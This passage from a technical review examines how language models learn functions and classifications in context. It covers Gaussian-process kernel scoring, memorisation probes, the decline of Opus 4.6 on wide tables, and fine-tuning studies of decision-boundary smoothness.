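The Matérn kernels have an extra setting, $\nu$, that controls how smooth the functions are. With $\nu = 1/2$, the formula is $k(d) = \exp(-d/\ell)$, and the functions are continuous but so jagged that they have no definite slope anywhere. With $\nu = 3/2$, the kernel that best matched Opus 4.6's maps, the functions have a slope everywhere but no definite curvature. As $\nu$ grows, the Matérn kernel approaches the squared exponential. Rasmussen and Williams think that values of 7/2 and above are probably very hard to tell apart from a finite set of noisy examples.

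To predict the output at a new input $x_*$, a Gaussian process needs the kernel values between all pairs of examples, which form a matrix $K$, and those between $x_*$ and each example, which form a vector $k_*$. If the examples have outputs $y$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the prediction is a normal distribution with mean and variance

$$\mu = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad s^2 = k(0) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_* + \sigma^2.$$

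The mean is a weighted sum of the examples' outputs. Without any data, the variance is $k(0)$ plus the noise variance, and it shrinks as examples accumulate nearby. It depends on the examples' inputs but not on their outputs.

With one noiseless example and $k(0) = 1$, the formulas reduce to $\mu = k(d)\,y$ and $s^2 = 1 - k(d)^2$. The kernels give the following values one unit from the example, with a length scale of 8.

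| Kernel | $k(1)$ | Standard deviation of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Matérn, $\nu = 1/2$ | 0.882 | 0.47 |
| Matérn, $\nu = 3/2$ | 0.980 | 0.20 |
| Matérn, $\nu = 5/2$ | 0.987 | 0.16 |
| Squared exponential | 0.992 | 0.12 |

All four means are close to the example's output, but the roughest kernel leaves almost four times as much uncertainty as the smoothest. This difference matters a lot when researchers use these kernels to score a language model.

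### Learning curves

Akata, Voudouris, Fortuin and Schulz used this approach in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*. They drew functions of one to four variables from Gaussian processes with known kernels, the squared exponential and the roughest Matérn, each with length scales of 1 and 8. For each function they picked 50 random inputs between 0 and 29 and added noise to the outputs. They then gave the model up to 49 of these examples in a prompt and asked it for the output at a new input. They mainly tested Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all at 4-bit precision.

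They compared the models' average error with two references. One was Gaussian process regression on the same examples. The other was the expected error of a 1-nearest-neighbour rule that copies the output of the closest example. Two noisy outputs a distance $d$ apart differ by a random amount with variance

$$V(d) = 2\sigma_f^2 + 2\sigma^2 - 2k(d),$$

where $\sigma_f^2 = k(0)$ is the variance of the functions. The expected error is $\sqrt{2V(d)/\pi}$, averaged over the likely distances to the nearest example.

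As the number of examples grew, Qwen's errors generally approached those of Gaussian process regression and were well below the 1-nearest-neighbour error. The 14B and 32B Qwen models did noticeably better than the 8B model but about as well as each other. Other model families did worse. Among the Llama models, only the 70B version ever beat 1-nearest-neighbour, and only occasionally. The Mistral models did very poorly.

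Beating 1-nearest-neighbour may not be very impressive here. The paper gives both the function variance and the noise variance as 0.001. With those values, always answering zero would give an average error of 0.036. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the noise in the closest example, so its average error is also 0.036 when that example is at exactly the same input, and rises to 0.050 when the examples are distant. Predicting with the exact function would still give an average error of 0.025.

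The experiments may not have used these values, since the paper implies elsewhere that the outputs had a range of about 1. If the function variance was actually 1, always answering zero would give an error of 0.80. Copying a neighbour 0.3 units away on a smooth function with length scale 8 would give an error of about 0.05, so the nearest-neighbour rule would be hard to beat.

The approach towards Gaussian process regression is better evidence of learning, although the comparison with that reference also has an odd result. On functions with short length scales, Qwen had a lower error than the Gaussian process after a few examples. No learner can do this on average if the Gaussian process has the same settings as the one that generated the functions. Either the difference was due to chance, or the regression used the wrong settings.

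### Scoring predictions under each kernel

Low error doesn't identify a model's inductive bias, because several kernels can predict well from the same examples. Akata and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from research on human learning. They gave the model's examples to Gaussian processes with different kernels and measured how probable each one made the model's answer. If a Gaussian process predicts a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the log-likelihood of an answer $\hat y$ is

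$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) - \frac{(\hat y - \mu)^2}{2s^2}.$$

The kernel with the highest average score is the best description of what the model seems to expect.

For functions of one input, the answers of all three Qwen models were most likely under the roughest kernel and least likely under the squared exponential, even when the true functions were smooth. The Llama and Gemma models showed the same pattern. People, by contrast, appear to favour smooth functions.

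The order changed with more inputs. The scores below are per-prediction averages for the 8B model on smooth functions, calculated from the published totals.

| Scoring kernel | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 4 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, $\nu = 1/2$ | −0.51 | −0.77 | −0.88 |
| Matérn, $\nu = 3/2$ | −0.11 | −0.60 | −0.83 |
| Matérn, $\nu = 5/2$ | −0.55 | −0.52 | −0.81 |
| Squared exponential | −446 | −0.37 | −0.75 |

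The best kernel is the Matérn with $\nu = 3/2$ for two inputs and the squared exponential for three and four. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models expect smoother functions when there are more inputs.

The four-input result may instead simply reflect how little the Gaussian processes learn from the examples, since fifty points cover a line densely but leave a four-dimensional space almost empty. The scoring processes had a variance of 1, and a normal distribution with that variance gives an answer at its mean a log-likelihood of −0.92. All the four-input scores are slightly above this, so they look like scores for answers close to the mean of a distribution that has barely narrowed. If so, the highest-scoring kernel is the one whose distribution narrowed the most, which would be the squared exponential because it assumes a stronger relationship between moderately distant points.

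The four-input scores were also the same, to three significant figures, whether the true functions were smooth or rough. Because these scores barely depend on the functions' outputs, they provide little evidence about which functions the model expects.

### Why rough kernels can win by default

The one-input result has a related problem, which Akata and colleagues call variance inflation. Suppose that at some query both kernels predict a normal distribution with mean 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the smooth kernel and 0.5 for the rough one.

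| Model's answer | Log-likelihood, smooth kernel | Log-likelihood, rough kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.38 | −0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | −0.25 |
| 0.3 | −3.12 | −0.41 |
| 0.8 | −30.62 | −1.51 |

The smooth kernel scores higher for answers within 0.18 of the mean, and the rough kernel scores higher for the rest. Being five times as wide lowers the rough kernel's score by at most 1.6 per answer, while a single answer of 0.8 lowers the smooth kernel's score by 32. If a model answers exactly 0 nine times and 0.8 once, the smooth kernel scores higher on nine of the ten answers, but the rough kernel has the higher average, −0.35 compared with −1.82.

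Akata and colleagues checked for this by replacing the language model with Gaussian processes. When a process with a squared exponential kernel made predictions about smooth functions, the analysis misclassified it as a rough learner, scoring its predictions as much more likely under the roughest kernel than under the squared exponential.

A wider distribution alone can't make the rough kernel score higher on a smooth learner's predictions. Draws from a distribution have a higher average log-likelihood under that distribution than under any other. In the example above, if the answers were random draws from the smooth kernel's distribution, that kernel would average 0.88 and the rough kernel −0.25. For the rough kernel to score higher, the scoring process must differ from the learner in some other way.

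The published settings suggest some candidates. The functions had length scales of 1 or 8, but the main comparison scored everything with a length scale of 8. The scoring processes also had a variance of 1, compared with the 0.001 given for the functions. With noise of 0.001, a process with a variance of 1 would attribute nearly every fluctuation in the examples to the function, so its mean would follow the noise. Any such mismatch moves the learner's answers away from the scoring mean, which worsens the score far more under the narrow distribution.

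### What survives the correction

To reduce the effect, Akata and colleagues assume that each answer contains extra noise. They add a variance $\tau^2$ to every kernel's prediction, changing $s^2$ to $s^2 + \tau^2$, and choose the single value of $\tau^2$ that maximises the likelihood of all the answers across all the kernels together.

In the two-distribution example, if every answer is 0.3 from the mean, the fitted $\tau^2$ is about 0.067. The smooth kernel's score rises from −3.12 to −0.22 and the rough kernel's falls from −0.41 to −0.49, so the smooth kernel now scores higher. The correction prevents a single bad answer from ruining a narrow distribution's score. But both kernels predict the same mean here, so the answers contain no evidence about which predicts better. The corrected score still depends on width and can favour the smooth kernel for that reason.

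After the correction, the language models' answers were more likely under smoother kernels for some of the functions they were predicting. The claim that the models expect rough functions of one input therefore doesn't hold in general.

Akata and colleagues report that a preference for short length scales remained after correction, although they give no table of the corrected scores. Before correction, the 8B model's average log-likelihood on smooth functions fell from −195 under a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1 to −6,390 with length scale 8. For the 14B model, it fell from −40 to −3,500. This preference fits the evidence that Opus 4.6 behaves like a local, distance-based learner in two dimensions.

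The uncorrected scores are so low that a few extreme mismatches must account for much of them. The predictive variance can't be lower than the noise variance, which was 0.001. An average of −6,390 therefore requires a root-mean-square gap of at least 3.6 between the model's answers and the Gaussian process's means. That is more than three times the apparent range of the outputs, so either the model or the Gaussian process must sometimes have been very wrong.

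A Gaussian process with length scale 8 could well be the one predicting poorly. If the true function has a length scale of 1, it can rise and fall several times within a distance over which a function with length scale 8 would hardly change. The process's mean still has to pass close to all the examples, so it can swing far outside their range. A language model that predicted the function accurately would then score badly under the long length scale. If the published averages combine functions of both length scales, part of the apparent preference may reflect good predictions of functions that did vary quickly. Extra noise in the score reduces the penalty for such a mismatch but doesn't remove its cause.

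The results for Qwen also agree less closely with the maps of Opus 4.6 than they might seem to, because "local" covers quite different distances in the two. The best match found by Garnelo and Czarnecki had the same smoothness as the kernel that scored best for Qwen with two inputs. Both had a stated length scale of 1, but Garnelo and Czarnecki's was in standard deviations of the inputs. For inputs spread evenly from 0 to 29, one standard deviation is 8.4, which would correspond to the long length scale in the Qwen experiments, the one that scored worst. This isn't a contradiction, because the two studies used different models and tasks, and the library may have adjusted the length scale during fitting.

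### Other ways to measure a model's assumptions

Likelihood scoring depends on a list of kernels and on assumptions about noise. Iterated learning, another method from psychology, avoids the list by feeding a model's answers back to it. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, told GPT-4 how many of 10 coin flips were heads and asked it to predict the number in 100 more. They used its answer as the coin's bias, simulated 10 new flips, and repeated the process 12 times in each of 100 chains. If the model answers by sampling from its updated beliefs, the chains should eventually show its prior, or what it believed before seeing any flips. GPT-4's answers clustered near 0% and 100% heads, much like those of people in earlier experiments.

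As with variance inflation, the procedure can produce that pattern without any such prior. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, consider a model that always repeats the observed proportion, so that 7 heads in 10 leads to a prediction of 70 in 100. Chance variation in the simulated flips moves the chain up and down until it reaches 0 or 10 heads, where it stays. A chain that starts at 7 heads has a 70% chance of ending at 10.

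Cui and Yu address this by varying the starting point, because a real prior should produce the same final distribution from any reasonable start. GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the start and closely matched the formula for a model that repeats proportions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results clustered around 50% heads, instead of the extremes, regardless of the start. When asked how long a person of a given age would live, all the models they tested converged to similar distributions from different starts, so the method seems to work better for that question.

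Underspecified examples require fewer assumptions. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 labelled texts in which two features predicted the labels equally well. In one prompt, every text with label 1 was a positive film review and every text with label 0 was a negative restaurant review. In the test texts, such as positive restaurant reviews, the two features pointed to different labels. The score is the share of test texts that the model labels according to a given feature, so 50% means no preference. Ma and colleagues' experiment with exchanged variable names relies on the same principle.

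Both versions strongly preferred sentiment to features such as length or punctuation. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the original GPT-3 followed the texts' genre (government or fiction) 88% of the time, while a version trained to follow instructions did so 29% of the time. Si and colleagues also tested how firmly the models held such preferences by changing half of the examples so that only the less favoured feature fitted them all. Averaged over the tasks, the instruction-trained version then followed that feature in 52% of its answers, up from 31%. A classical learner that considered only those two features would have switched completely, because the favoured feature now contradicted half of its training set.

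## Why the match breaks down with more features

When each point has two coordinates, Opus 4.6 labels points much as a distance-based learner does, but most real tables have many more columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki looked for the same resemblance in tables with up to 60 features and did not find it. The best of their 252 classical learners matched the model's label on only 64.8% of rows, compared with 91.6% of grid points in two dimensions.

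They began with two artificial datasets and 17 well-known real ones, on subjects such as iris flowers, glass fragments and sonar echoes. The model received each dataset as plain-text tables with columns numbered instead of named. They split the rows into fifths and had the model label each fifth using the other four as examples. They did this with five different splits, which gave 25 sets of labels per dataset.

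### Checking for memorised answers

Datasets like these appear in many tutorials, so a model may have seen the answers during training. To test this, Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every row of one class from the examples and asked the model to label those rows. A nearest-neighbour classifier given examples of only two iris species can only predict those two, so it mislabels every flower of the third. All eight classical methods they tested scored zero for the same reason. Opus 4.6 gave the missing label almost every time for the iris and breast cancer data, and often for the wine and banknote data.

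Garnelo and Czarnecki conclude that the model had memorised these four datasets, but it could also have inferred some of the labels by elimination. The breast cancer data have two classes, and the instruction in the main experiments mentioned both class 0 and class 1. If the memorisation probe used the same instruction, a model that saw only examples of class 0 could sensibly answer 1 for rows unlike any of them.

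There is separate evidence that other models memorised iris and wine. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 consecutive rows of a dataset and asked for the next row word for word. GPT-4 could consistently reproduce both datasets in full. Memorisation also inflated accuracy. On Titanic passenger data, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 96% to 82% when Bordt and colleagues slightly altered some digits and disguised names and ticket numbers. Similar changes made no difference on datasets released after the models' training.

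Running the probe again with slightly altered numbers would help distinguish recall from elimination. Excluding the four datasets was the cautious choice either way, though it may have removed some of the easiest tasks for the model.

Garnelo and Czarnecki dropped another four datasets because no classical method did better than always guessing the most common class. Surprisingly, one of these was the tic-tac-toe dataset, where the label is whether the first player has won. The nine squares fully determine that label, so there is a rule to learn even if the classical methods missed it. The remaining 11 datasets have between 4 and 60 features and between 150 and 690 rows.

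Contamination is a problem across this field. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization*, re-examined Tabula-8B, a language model built for tables, on 165 datasets. Some of its best results came from datasets whose test rows were all in its training data. For classification into two or more categories, the model's median improvement over guessing the most common class was close to zero.

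### Five suspected causes

Opus 4.6 averaged 64.3% accuracy on the 11 datasets, well behind the classical methods. To combine datasets of different difficulty, Garnelo and Czarnecki used the score

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{accuracy of the most common class}}{\text{best classical accuracy} - \text{accuracy of the most common class}}.$$

If the most common class makes up 60% of the rows and the best classical method is 90% accurate, a model with 72% accuracy scores 0.4. The best classical accuracy always comes from the original data, so a method can score above 1 on an easier version of that data.

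They then tested five possible reasons for the model's poor results.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping classes | Move one class away from another in five steps | Score rises by 0.089 per step, against 0.368 for logistic regression |
| Table format | Include the correct label as an extra column | Near-perfect at most sizes, with up to 60 other columns |
| Numerical precision | Round to one, four or eight decimal places | No change |
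| Number of labels requested | Ask for all the test labels at once, half or a quarter | Scores of 0.42, 0.41 and 0.41 |
| Number of features | Mix the columns at random into tables of different widths | Score falls by 0.009 per added feature |

In the first test, they moved class 1 along the line between the two classes' centres, from the point where the centres coincided to the point where the classes just stopped overlapping along that line. At that second point, all the classical methods succeeded, but the model got only about 40% of the way from guessing the most common class to full accuracy. Overlap therefore can't be the main problem. The test still required the model to combine columns, though, because the line between the centres usually doesn't align with any single column.

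The extra-column test shows that the model can find a column in a wide table and copy from it. This rules out an inability to read down a column once the table has become lines of text. It also makes prompt length a less likely cause, since the model copied correctly from tables with 60 other columns. But copying one value is much easier than weighing up 60, so the model may still have trouble combining information over a long prompt.

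### Adding columns without adding information

Comparing datasets with few and many features would not be a fair test, because they differ in other ways as well. Garnelo and Czarnecki used random projection, which changes the number of columns in a dataset while keeping its rows and labels. Each new column is a weighted sum of all the old ones, with randomly chosen weights. In matrix form, a row $x$ with $D$ features becomes

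$$x' = xR,$$

where $R$ is a random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns. They increased $d$ through 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the original number of features.

A random projection roughly preserves the distances between rows only if it produces enough new columns. If the weights are centred on zero, the squared distance between two rows is typically off by about 100% with two new columns and 25% with 32. A wider projected table therefore contains more of the original information, which should help any learner that can use it.

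The eight classical methods stayed level or improved as the number of features grew, with slopes between 0.000 and 0.012 per feature. Only Opus 4.6 got worse. On most datasets with 16 or more features, it did no better than guessing the most common class.

A second experiment held the information exactly constant. Garnelo and Czarnecki took their 20 two-dimensional tasks and used random matrices to lift them into 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 features. For example, four new columns might be

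$$0.5x_1 - 0.2x_2, \quad -0.7x_1 + 0.4x_2, \quad 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2, \quad 0.6x_1 + 0.3x_2.$$

The point (3, 1) then becomes (1.3, −1.7, 1.2, 2.1). The first two new columns are enough to recover the original point, so a learner could ignore the others. The accuracy of the classical methods again stayed level or improved, while the model's accuracy fell rapidly.

This is the best evidence in the study that the number of columns itself causes the problem. Distance-based methods often struggle with many features because points become almost equally far apart. That can't happen here, because the lifted points still lie on a plane. With 64 columns and weights centred on zero, the distances between points also keep nearly the same proportions as in the original. A learner that compared distances across all the columns would therefore draw nearly the same map as before, so Opus 4.6 does something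 different in 64 dimensions from what it does in two.

The match may break down because more features require more arithmetic. Finding the nearest of 60 examples takes 120 subtractions per query with two features and 3,840 with 64. A model that estimates distances without writing out the sums might manage with two features but not with 64. Garnelo and Czarnecki had no access to the model's internals and do not settle on a mechanism.

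### A poor match with every classical learner

On the 11 datasets, the 30 closest classical learners each agreed with Opus 4.6 on 64.0% to 64.8% of rows. They included shallow random forests, which combine many small decision trees, and Gaussian processes with long length scales. These differences are too small to favour any family of learners, whereas in two dimensions one family was clearly the closest match.

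Agreement of 64.8% is low even for a model that makes many mistakes. On a two-class task where a classical learner is 85% accurate and the model is 64.3% accurate, the two would agree on 60.0% of rows if their errors were unrelated, and on 79.3% if their errors overlapped as much as possible. The 64.8% is much closer to the first figure. This comparison is only a rough guide, because some datasets have up to eight classes.

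The drop from 91.6% to 64.8% also exaggerates the effect of extra features, because the two comparisons differed in several other ways:

- On the grid, each label was the winner of ten votes. On the 11 datasets, it came from a single answer sampled at temperature 1.
- On the grid, each example's coordinates and label were on the same line. The larger datasets had their features and labels in separate files, so the model had to match them up by position.
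- The artificial grid tasks covered the plane evenly, while the rows of real datasets include many that are hard for any method.

Another of their experiments suggests that prompt format could matter a lot. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave the model the same 20 two-dimensional tasks in separate files, with 160 examples each, and asked it to label 40 points and explain its rule. Its labels failed to match the true pattern in 10 of the 20 tasks, even though it had more examples than for the grid maps. The request for an explanation and the lack of a vote may also have contributed. The use of files can't explain why accuracy fell as columns were added, because the model received files at every width, but it could account for some of the gap in agreement.

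A fairer comparison would map the 400 grid points into 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 features, keep the grid protocol with its ten votes, and rank the classical learners at each number of features. This would show whether the match with distance-based learners weakens gradually or disappears at a particular number.

### How much guessing could explain

If a model follows an ordinary classifier but guesses more often as the table gets wider, no classical learner would match it closely. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested one version of this idea. For each classical learner $m$, they replaced some predictions with the most common class in the examples. The probability of a replacement with $d$ features was

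$$z_d = \sigma(a_m d + b_m),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from logistic regression. The settings $a_m$ and $b_m$ control how fast guessing increases with the number of features and how common it is to begin with. Garnelo and Czarnecki chose both to make each learner agree with Opus 4.6 as often as possible.

Among the 30 closest learners, the largest gain was 0.64 percentage points and the average was 0.38. The paper concludes that adding random guessing to a standard classifier doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour.

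A small gain alone is weak evidence for that, because two sets of random guesses rarely fall on the same rows. Suppose the model copied a classical learner but replaced a random 30% of the learner's labels with the most common class, which the learner predicts half the time. The unaltered learner would agree with the model on 85% of rows. Adding the same rate of guessing to the learner would lower the agreement to 79%.

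The agreement rates are better evidence. Suppose the model labels rows as one of the 252 learners would, except for a share $z$ where it guesses the most common class. The unaltered learner then agrees with the model on $1 - z/2$ of rows, and a rule that always picks the most common class agrees on $1/2 + z/2$. For any $z$, at least one of these is 75% or more. The tuned version can switch from the learner to the most common class as the number of features grows, so it should reach about 75% too. The best published result after tuning was 65.2%, so the model was not simply one of these learners with a growing share of most-common-class guesses.

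The result doesn't rule out other kinds of guessing. In a two-class task, a model that guessed with even odds on 70% of rows and copied a classical learner on the rest would agree with that learner on 65%. Garnelo and Czarnecki report that the model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it will guess. The model might also apply a consistent rule to only a few of the columns, which the library would miss because its learners received every column.

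Asking the model the same question twice would help distinguish these explanations. A model that guesses at random would often change its answers, while one that applies a fixed rule to three columns would mostly repeat them. Researchers could then train nearest neighbours on small subsets of the columns and look for a better match.

### One model and one way of asking

The results with many features come from Opus 4.6 alone. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested Qwen3-235B only on the two-dimensional maps, and nobody appears to have published the same experiment on a later model. All the datasets are small, partly because long prompts are expensive. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that a table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens, far more than the model accepts.

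The model also received raw numbers, while some of the classical methods first rescaled every column to a similar range. One column of a raw table might contain values in the hundreds and another values below 0.01, and a random mixture of the two would mostly reflect the first. But the nearest-neighbour, tree and boosting methods in the main comparison received the same unscaled numbers and did not deteriorate. Scaling might still matter more for a language model, which has to read small differences as digits.

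A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, objected that the paper never states how much reasoning the model was allowed. This is a serious omission, because a model that works through the numbers step by step might do much better. The published settings limit each request to 16,000 output tokens and 60 seconds. The time limit probably filtered out few long answers. The researchers repeated any request that failed, but the random projection experiment needed only 1,531 attempts to get 1,500 answers. Asking for a quarter as many labels also left about four times as much room to reason about each one, and accuracy did not improve, though the model may not have used the extra room.

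Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, which builds models specifically for tables, and both researchers wrote its white paper, *Developing Foundation Models for Real-World Tabular Data*. The company benefits if general language models are bad at this task, and the study recommends purpose-built models, so an independent replication would be useful. The study describes its experiments in enough detail for others to repeat them.

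Çelik and Purucker reply in *Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?*, written for Prior Labs, a company with a similar interest that makes the tabular model TabPFN. They cite the study in support of the common view that language models are poor at predicting from tables, but say that nobody has exhaustive benchmark numbers to back it up. They attribute the gap in benchmarks to cost, contaminated datasets and the influence of the text format. They also think language models do well with no more than 64 labelled rows, because understanding what the columns mean then matters more than statistical learning.

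### Evidence from other models

Bordt and colleagues had found a similar decline two years earlier. They drew each feature from a normal distribution and labelled the points by which side of a random straight boundary they fell on. With 20 examples and two features, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about as accurate as 1-nearest-neighbour and logistic regression. As the number of features grew, the language models' accuracy fell faster than that of the classical methods.

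The inputs were already on a common scale, so differences in scale don't explain this decline. More examples helped GPT-4. With eight features and 200 examples, it roughly matched 1-nearest-neighbour, though logistic regression remained better. GPT-4 may therefore still have been able to learn with more features but needed more examples to do so. However, the extra features made this task harder for every method, so this is a less clean test than lifting two-dimensional data into more dimensions.

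*Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova et al., 2026) introduced TabLens, a benchmark that includes 35 artificial datasets with between 5 and 50 features. It measures performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive row above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. With 16 examples, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.60 to 0.75 on the five-feature datasets, but only from 0.56 to 0.58 with ten features and not noticeably with 50. Across the models, examples gave a consistent and significant improvement only with five features.

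The pattern resembles the one for Opus 4.6, but Grushina and colleagues made the labelling rule more complex as they added features. TabPFN's scores fell as well, so the harder rules must explain at least part of the decline. The scores without examples are also hard to interpret. The prompts contained no column names or task description, so nothing in them indicated which rows were positive. A model could still average above 0.5 because Grushina and colleagues replaced any score below 0.5 with one minus that score, turning 0.4 into 0.6.

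The decline is compatible with Akata and colleagues' finding, in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, that Qwen's errors did not differ noticeably between functions of one input and functions of four. At the average rate for Opus 4.6, going from one feature to four would lower the score by only 0.027. That would be easy to miss, especially if their functions were as noisy as the published settings imply. Repeating the function experiment with 16 or 32 inputs would be a better test.

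Language models can still be useful on wide tables with meaningful column names. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) reports that four language models were much less accurate at classifying patients and emails when the prompt left out the column names and the task description. The models had no examples with either prompt, so the difference came from what they already knew about the subject. On TabLens, which includes real datasets with up to 41 features, Qwen3-14B scored 0.73 without any examples when it had the names and a description, but 0.60 without them. In the study of Opus 4.6, the columns had only numbers, so it measured how well the model learns from examples rather than what it knows about diabetes or spam.

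A model can also do well on a wide table if another program finds the relevant rows first. Gemma3-27B did so when it received only the eight closest rows. The retrieval program had already compared the rows across all the features, so the model only had to make its prediction from those eight.

### Predicting labels and writing a classifier

In all of these experiments, the language model had to supply the labels itself. Many models can now also write and run code, and someone with a table of 60 columns would normally let the model do so. It could fit a logistic regression with a few lines of scikit-learn, and the number of columns would then cause little difficulty.

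*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on tasks with exact rules, such as whether a number is prime. They split 200 labelled examples into a training set and a validation set. The language model used the training examples to propose programs that might have produced the labels. A separate procedure ran each program on the validation examples and kept the one with the fewest errors.

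This procedure often recovered the exact rule and worked on inputs much longer than those in the examples. For prime numbers, the model first suggested simple rules about digits, then rules about remainders after division, and finally a standard test for primes that matched every label. When the language model instead had to predict labels from examples in its prompt, it often failed to generalise reliably. These tasks suit programs unusually well because a short rule determines every label, and medical or financial records rarely have such a rule.

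When a language model classifies by writing code, its decision boundary reflects the method it chose. A decision tree, for example, will produce horizontal and vertical edges. The model's own inductive bias then lies in which programs it proposes, so researchers would learn more about that bias by recording which methods the model chooses across many datasets than by mapping the boundaries.

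## Changing the boundary by training or by choosing examples

The fragmented decision boundaries mapped in 2024 could come from the transformer architecture, the training text, or the way a prompt writes numbers as digits. Mapping untuned models can't separate these causes, because all the models in that study shared all three. Researchers can learn more by changing one thing at a time. If a model's boundary becomes smooth when they change its weights but keep its architecture and the prompt format, then neither the architecture nor the format was forcing the boundary to be irregular.

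### One task or a thousand

Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned a Llama model on the 128 examples of a single task, and its boundary stayed irregular. This training rewarded only correct labels on those 128 points, so the model's existing biases still determined its predictions between them.

They then fine-tuned Llama models on 1,000 synthetic tasks, with straight, circular and half-moon boundaries in equal proportions. Each task had 256 labelled points. The first $m$ of these, a random number between 8 and 128, served as in-context examples, and the model learned to predict the remaining labels by minimising

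$$-\sum_{i=m+1}^{256} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, S_{i-1}),$$

averaged over the tasks. Here $S_{i-1}$ stands for all the labelled points that come before point $i$. No single way of labelling the plane fits all 1,000 tasks, so the model can only do well by working out a new boundary from each prompt.

After this training, four Llama models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters produced smoother boundaries on test tasks with the same three shapes but harder settings. For instance, the inner circle was 10% to 40% of the size of the outer one in training and 50% to 90% in testing.

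The comparison with single-task tuning does not isolate the effect of task variety, because the 1,000 tasks also contained far more labels to predict (about 188,000, compared with 128 in the single task). The paper also describes the training points as random points from the grid, so the models may have received correct labels in regions that ordinary examples leave empty, where a map depends most on the learner's bias.

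Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B only on two-class tasks with straight boundaries, and its maps became smoother on circles, half-moons and tasks with three or four classes as well. This makes it less likely that the models had just memorised three shapes. A model that had only learned to draw straight lines would have failed on the circles, so this one must have learned something more general, perhaps that nearby points usually share a label. But this evidence is weak, because they again judged smoothness by eye.

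### Which layers need to change

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned different parts of Llama-3-8B separately. Tuning the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, made the boundary smoother. Tuning the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the prompt, also made it smoother. Tuning only the output layer, which turns the model's final activations into logits, smoothed it less.

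The mathematics of the output layer suggests why. If $h(x)$ is the model's final activation for a query $x$, the logit lead of "Foo" over "Bar" is

$$(w_{\text{Foo}} - w_{\text{Bar}}) \cdot h(x),$$

where $w_{\text{Foo}}$ and $w_{\text{Bar}}$ are the output layer's weights for the two labels. Training this layer changes the weights but not $h(x)$. If the activations jump around between neighbouring queries, the output layer can only look for a direction in which they happen to vary smoothly. Changing an earlier layer can make the activations themselves smoother.

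Tuning the embedding layer worked, which fits the suspicion that tokenisation contributes to the problem. Llama 3 has separate tokens for 41 and 42, and training could bring their embeddings closer together. But tuning the attention layers also worked, without changing the embeddings, so training can compensate for poor number embeddings.

In another version, Zhao and colleagues froze the main body of the model and attached new input or output layers. The new input layer received the coordinates as numbers instead of text. Again, replacing the input layer gave a smoother boundary than replacing only the output layer. This suggests that a transformer pretrained on text can support a smooth boundary without changes to its main body, although the new input layer may account for much of the smoothness.

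### The same examples in the prompt or in the weights

Fine-tuning on a single task is a useful comparison because it gives the model the same examples in a different way. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B the same examples either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. Each input was a pair of whole numbers below 100, and the true boundary was a straight line at a chosen angle. They mapped all 10,000 possible inputs.

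The two methods reached similar accuracy but generalised differently. With examples in the prompt, the model had two distinctive biases, which were clearest when there were few examples:

- It reused labels along rows and columns. If (41, 63) had the label "Baz", other points with a first number of 41 or a second number of 63 tended to get the same label.
- It favoured boundaries near the diagonal, as if it were asking which of the two numbers was larger. When the true boundary was at 30°, the model's boundary was too steep, and when it was at 60°, it was too shallow.

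The row-and-column bias could explain some of the fragmentation in the 2024 maps. The point (41, 5) is in the same column as the example at (41, 63) but 58 units away, so a distance-based learner would usually label it from a closer example. A model that copies labels along columns could give it the label of (41, 63), producing a thin stripe. Where stripes from different examples cross, they would break up the regions. Nobody has checked the 2024 maps for such stripes, but they would be easy to find by comparing each patch with the coordinates of the examples.

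Fine-tuning reduced the model's bias towards diagonal boundaries but did not remove all bias. The fine-tuned model was still more accurate when the boundary was horizontal, vertical or exactly diagonal than at other angles.

Prompting also made the model sensitive to patterns in the order of the labels. When the examples alternated between class 1 and class 2, the model labelled every query class 1, the next label in the sequence, even for points that the prompt had labelled class 2. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

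Confavreux and colleagues also found the row, column and diagonal biases in Qwen and Gemma models, and suggest that at least part of the cause is the nature of language data rather than any particular architecture. The shared biases don't establish this, because Llama, Qwen and Gemma are all transformers with broadly similar designs, so the biases could come from either the data or the architecture. Fine-tuning reduced the diagonal bias without changing the architecture, which is better evidence against a purely architectural cause. Both kinds of bias also appeared, more weakly, when adjectives ranging from "abysmal" to "amazing" replaced the numbers, so digits can't be the only cause.

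Their study is also one of the few to score smoothness. The score is one minus the share of grid points that differ from at least two of their four neighbours. It works well for isolated errors, each of which lowers it by one grid point's share of the total, but it depends slightly on the boundary's angle. A straight vertical boundary scores 1, while a straight diagonal one scores 0.98 on this grid because the grid turns it into a staircase.

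### Choosing more informative examples

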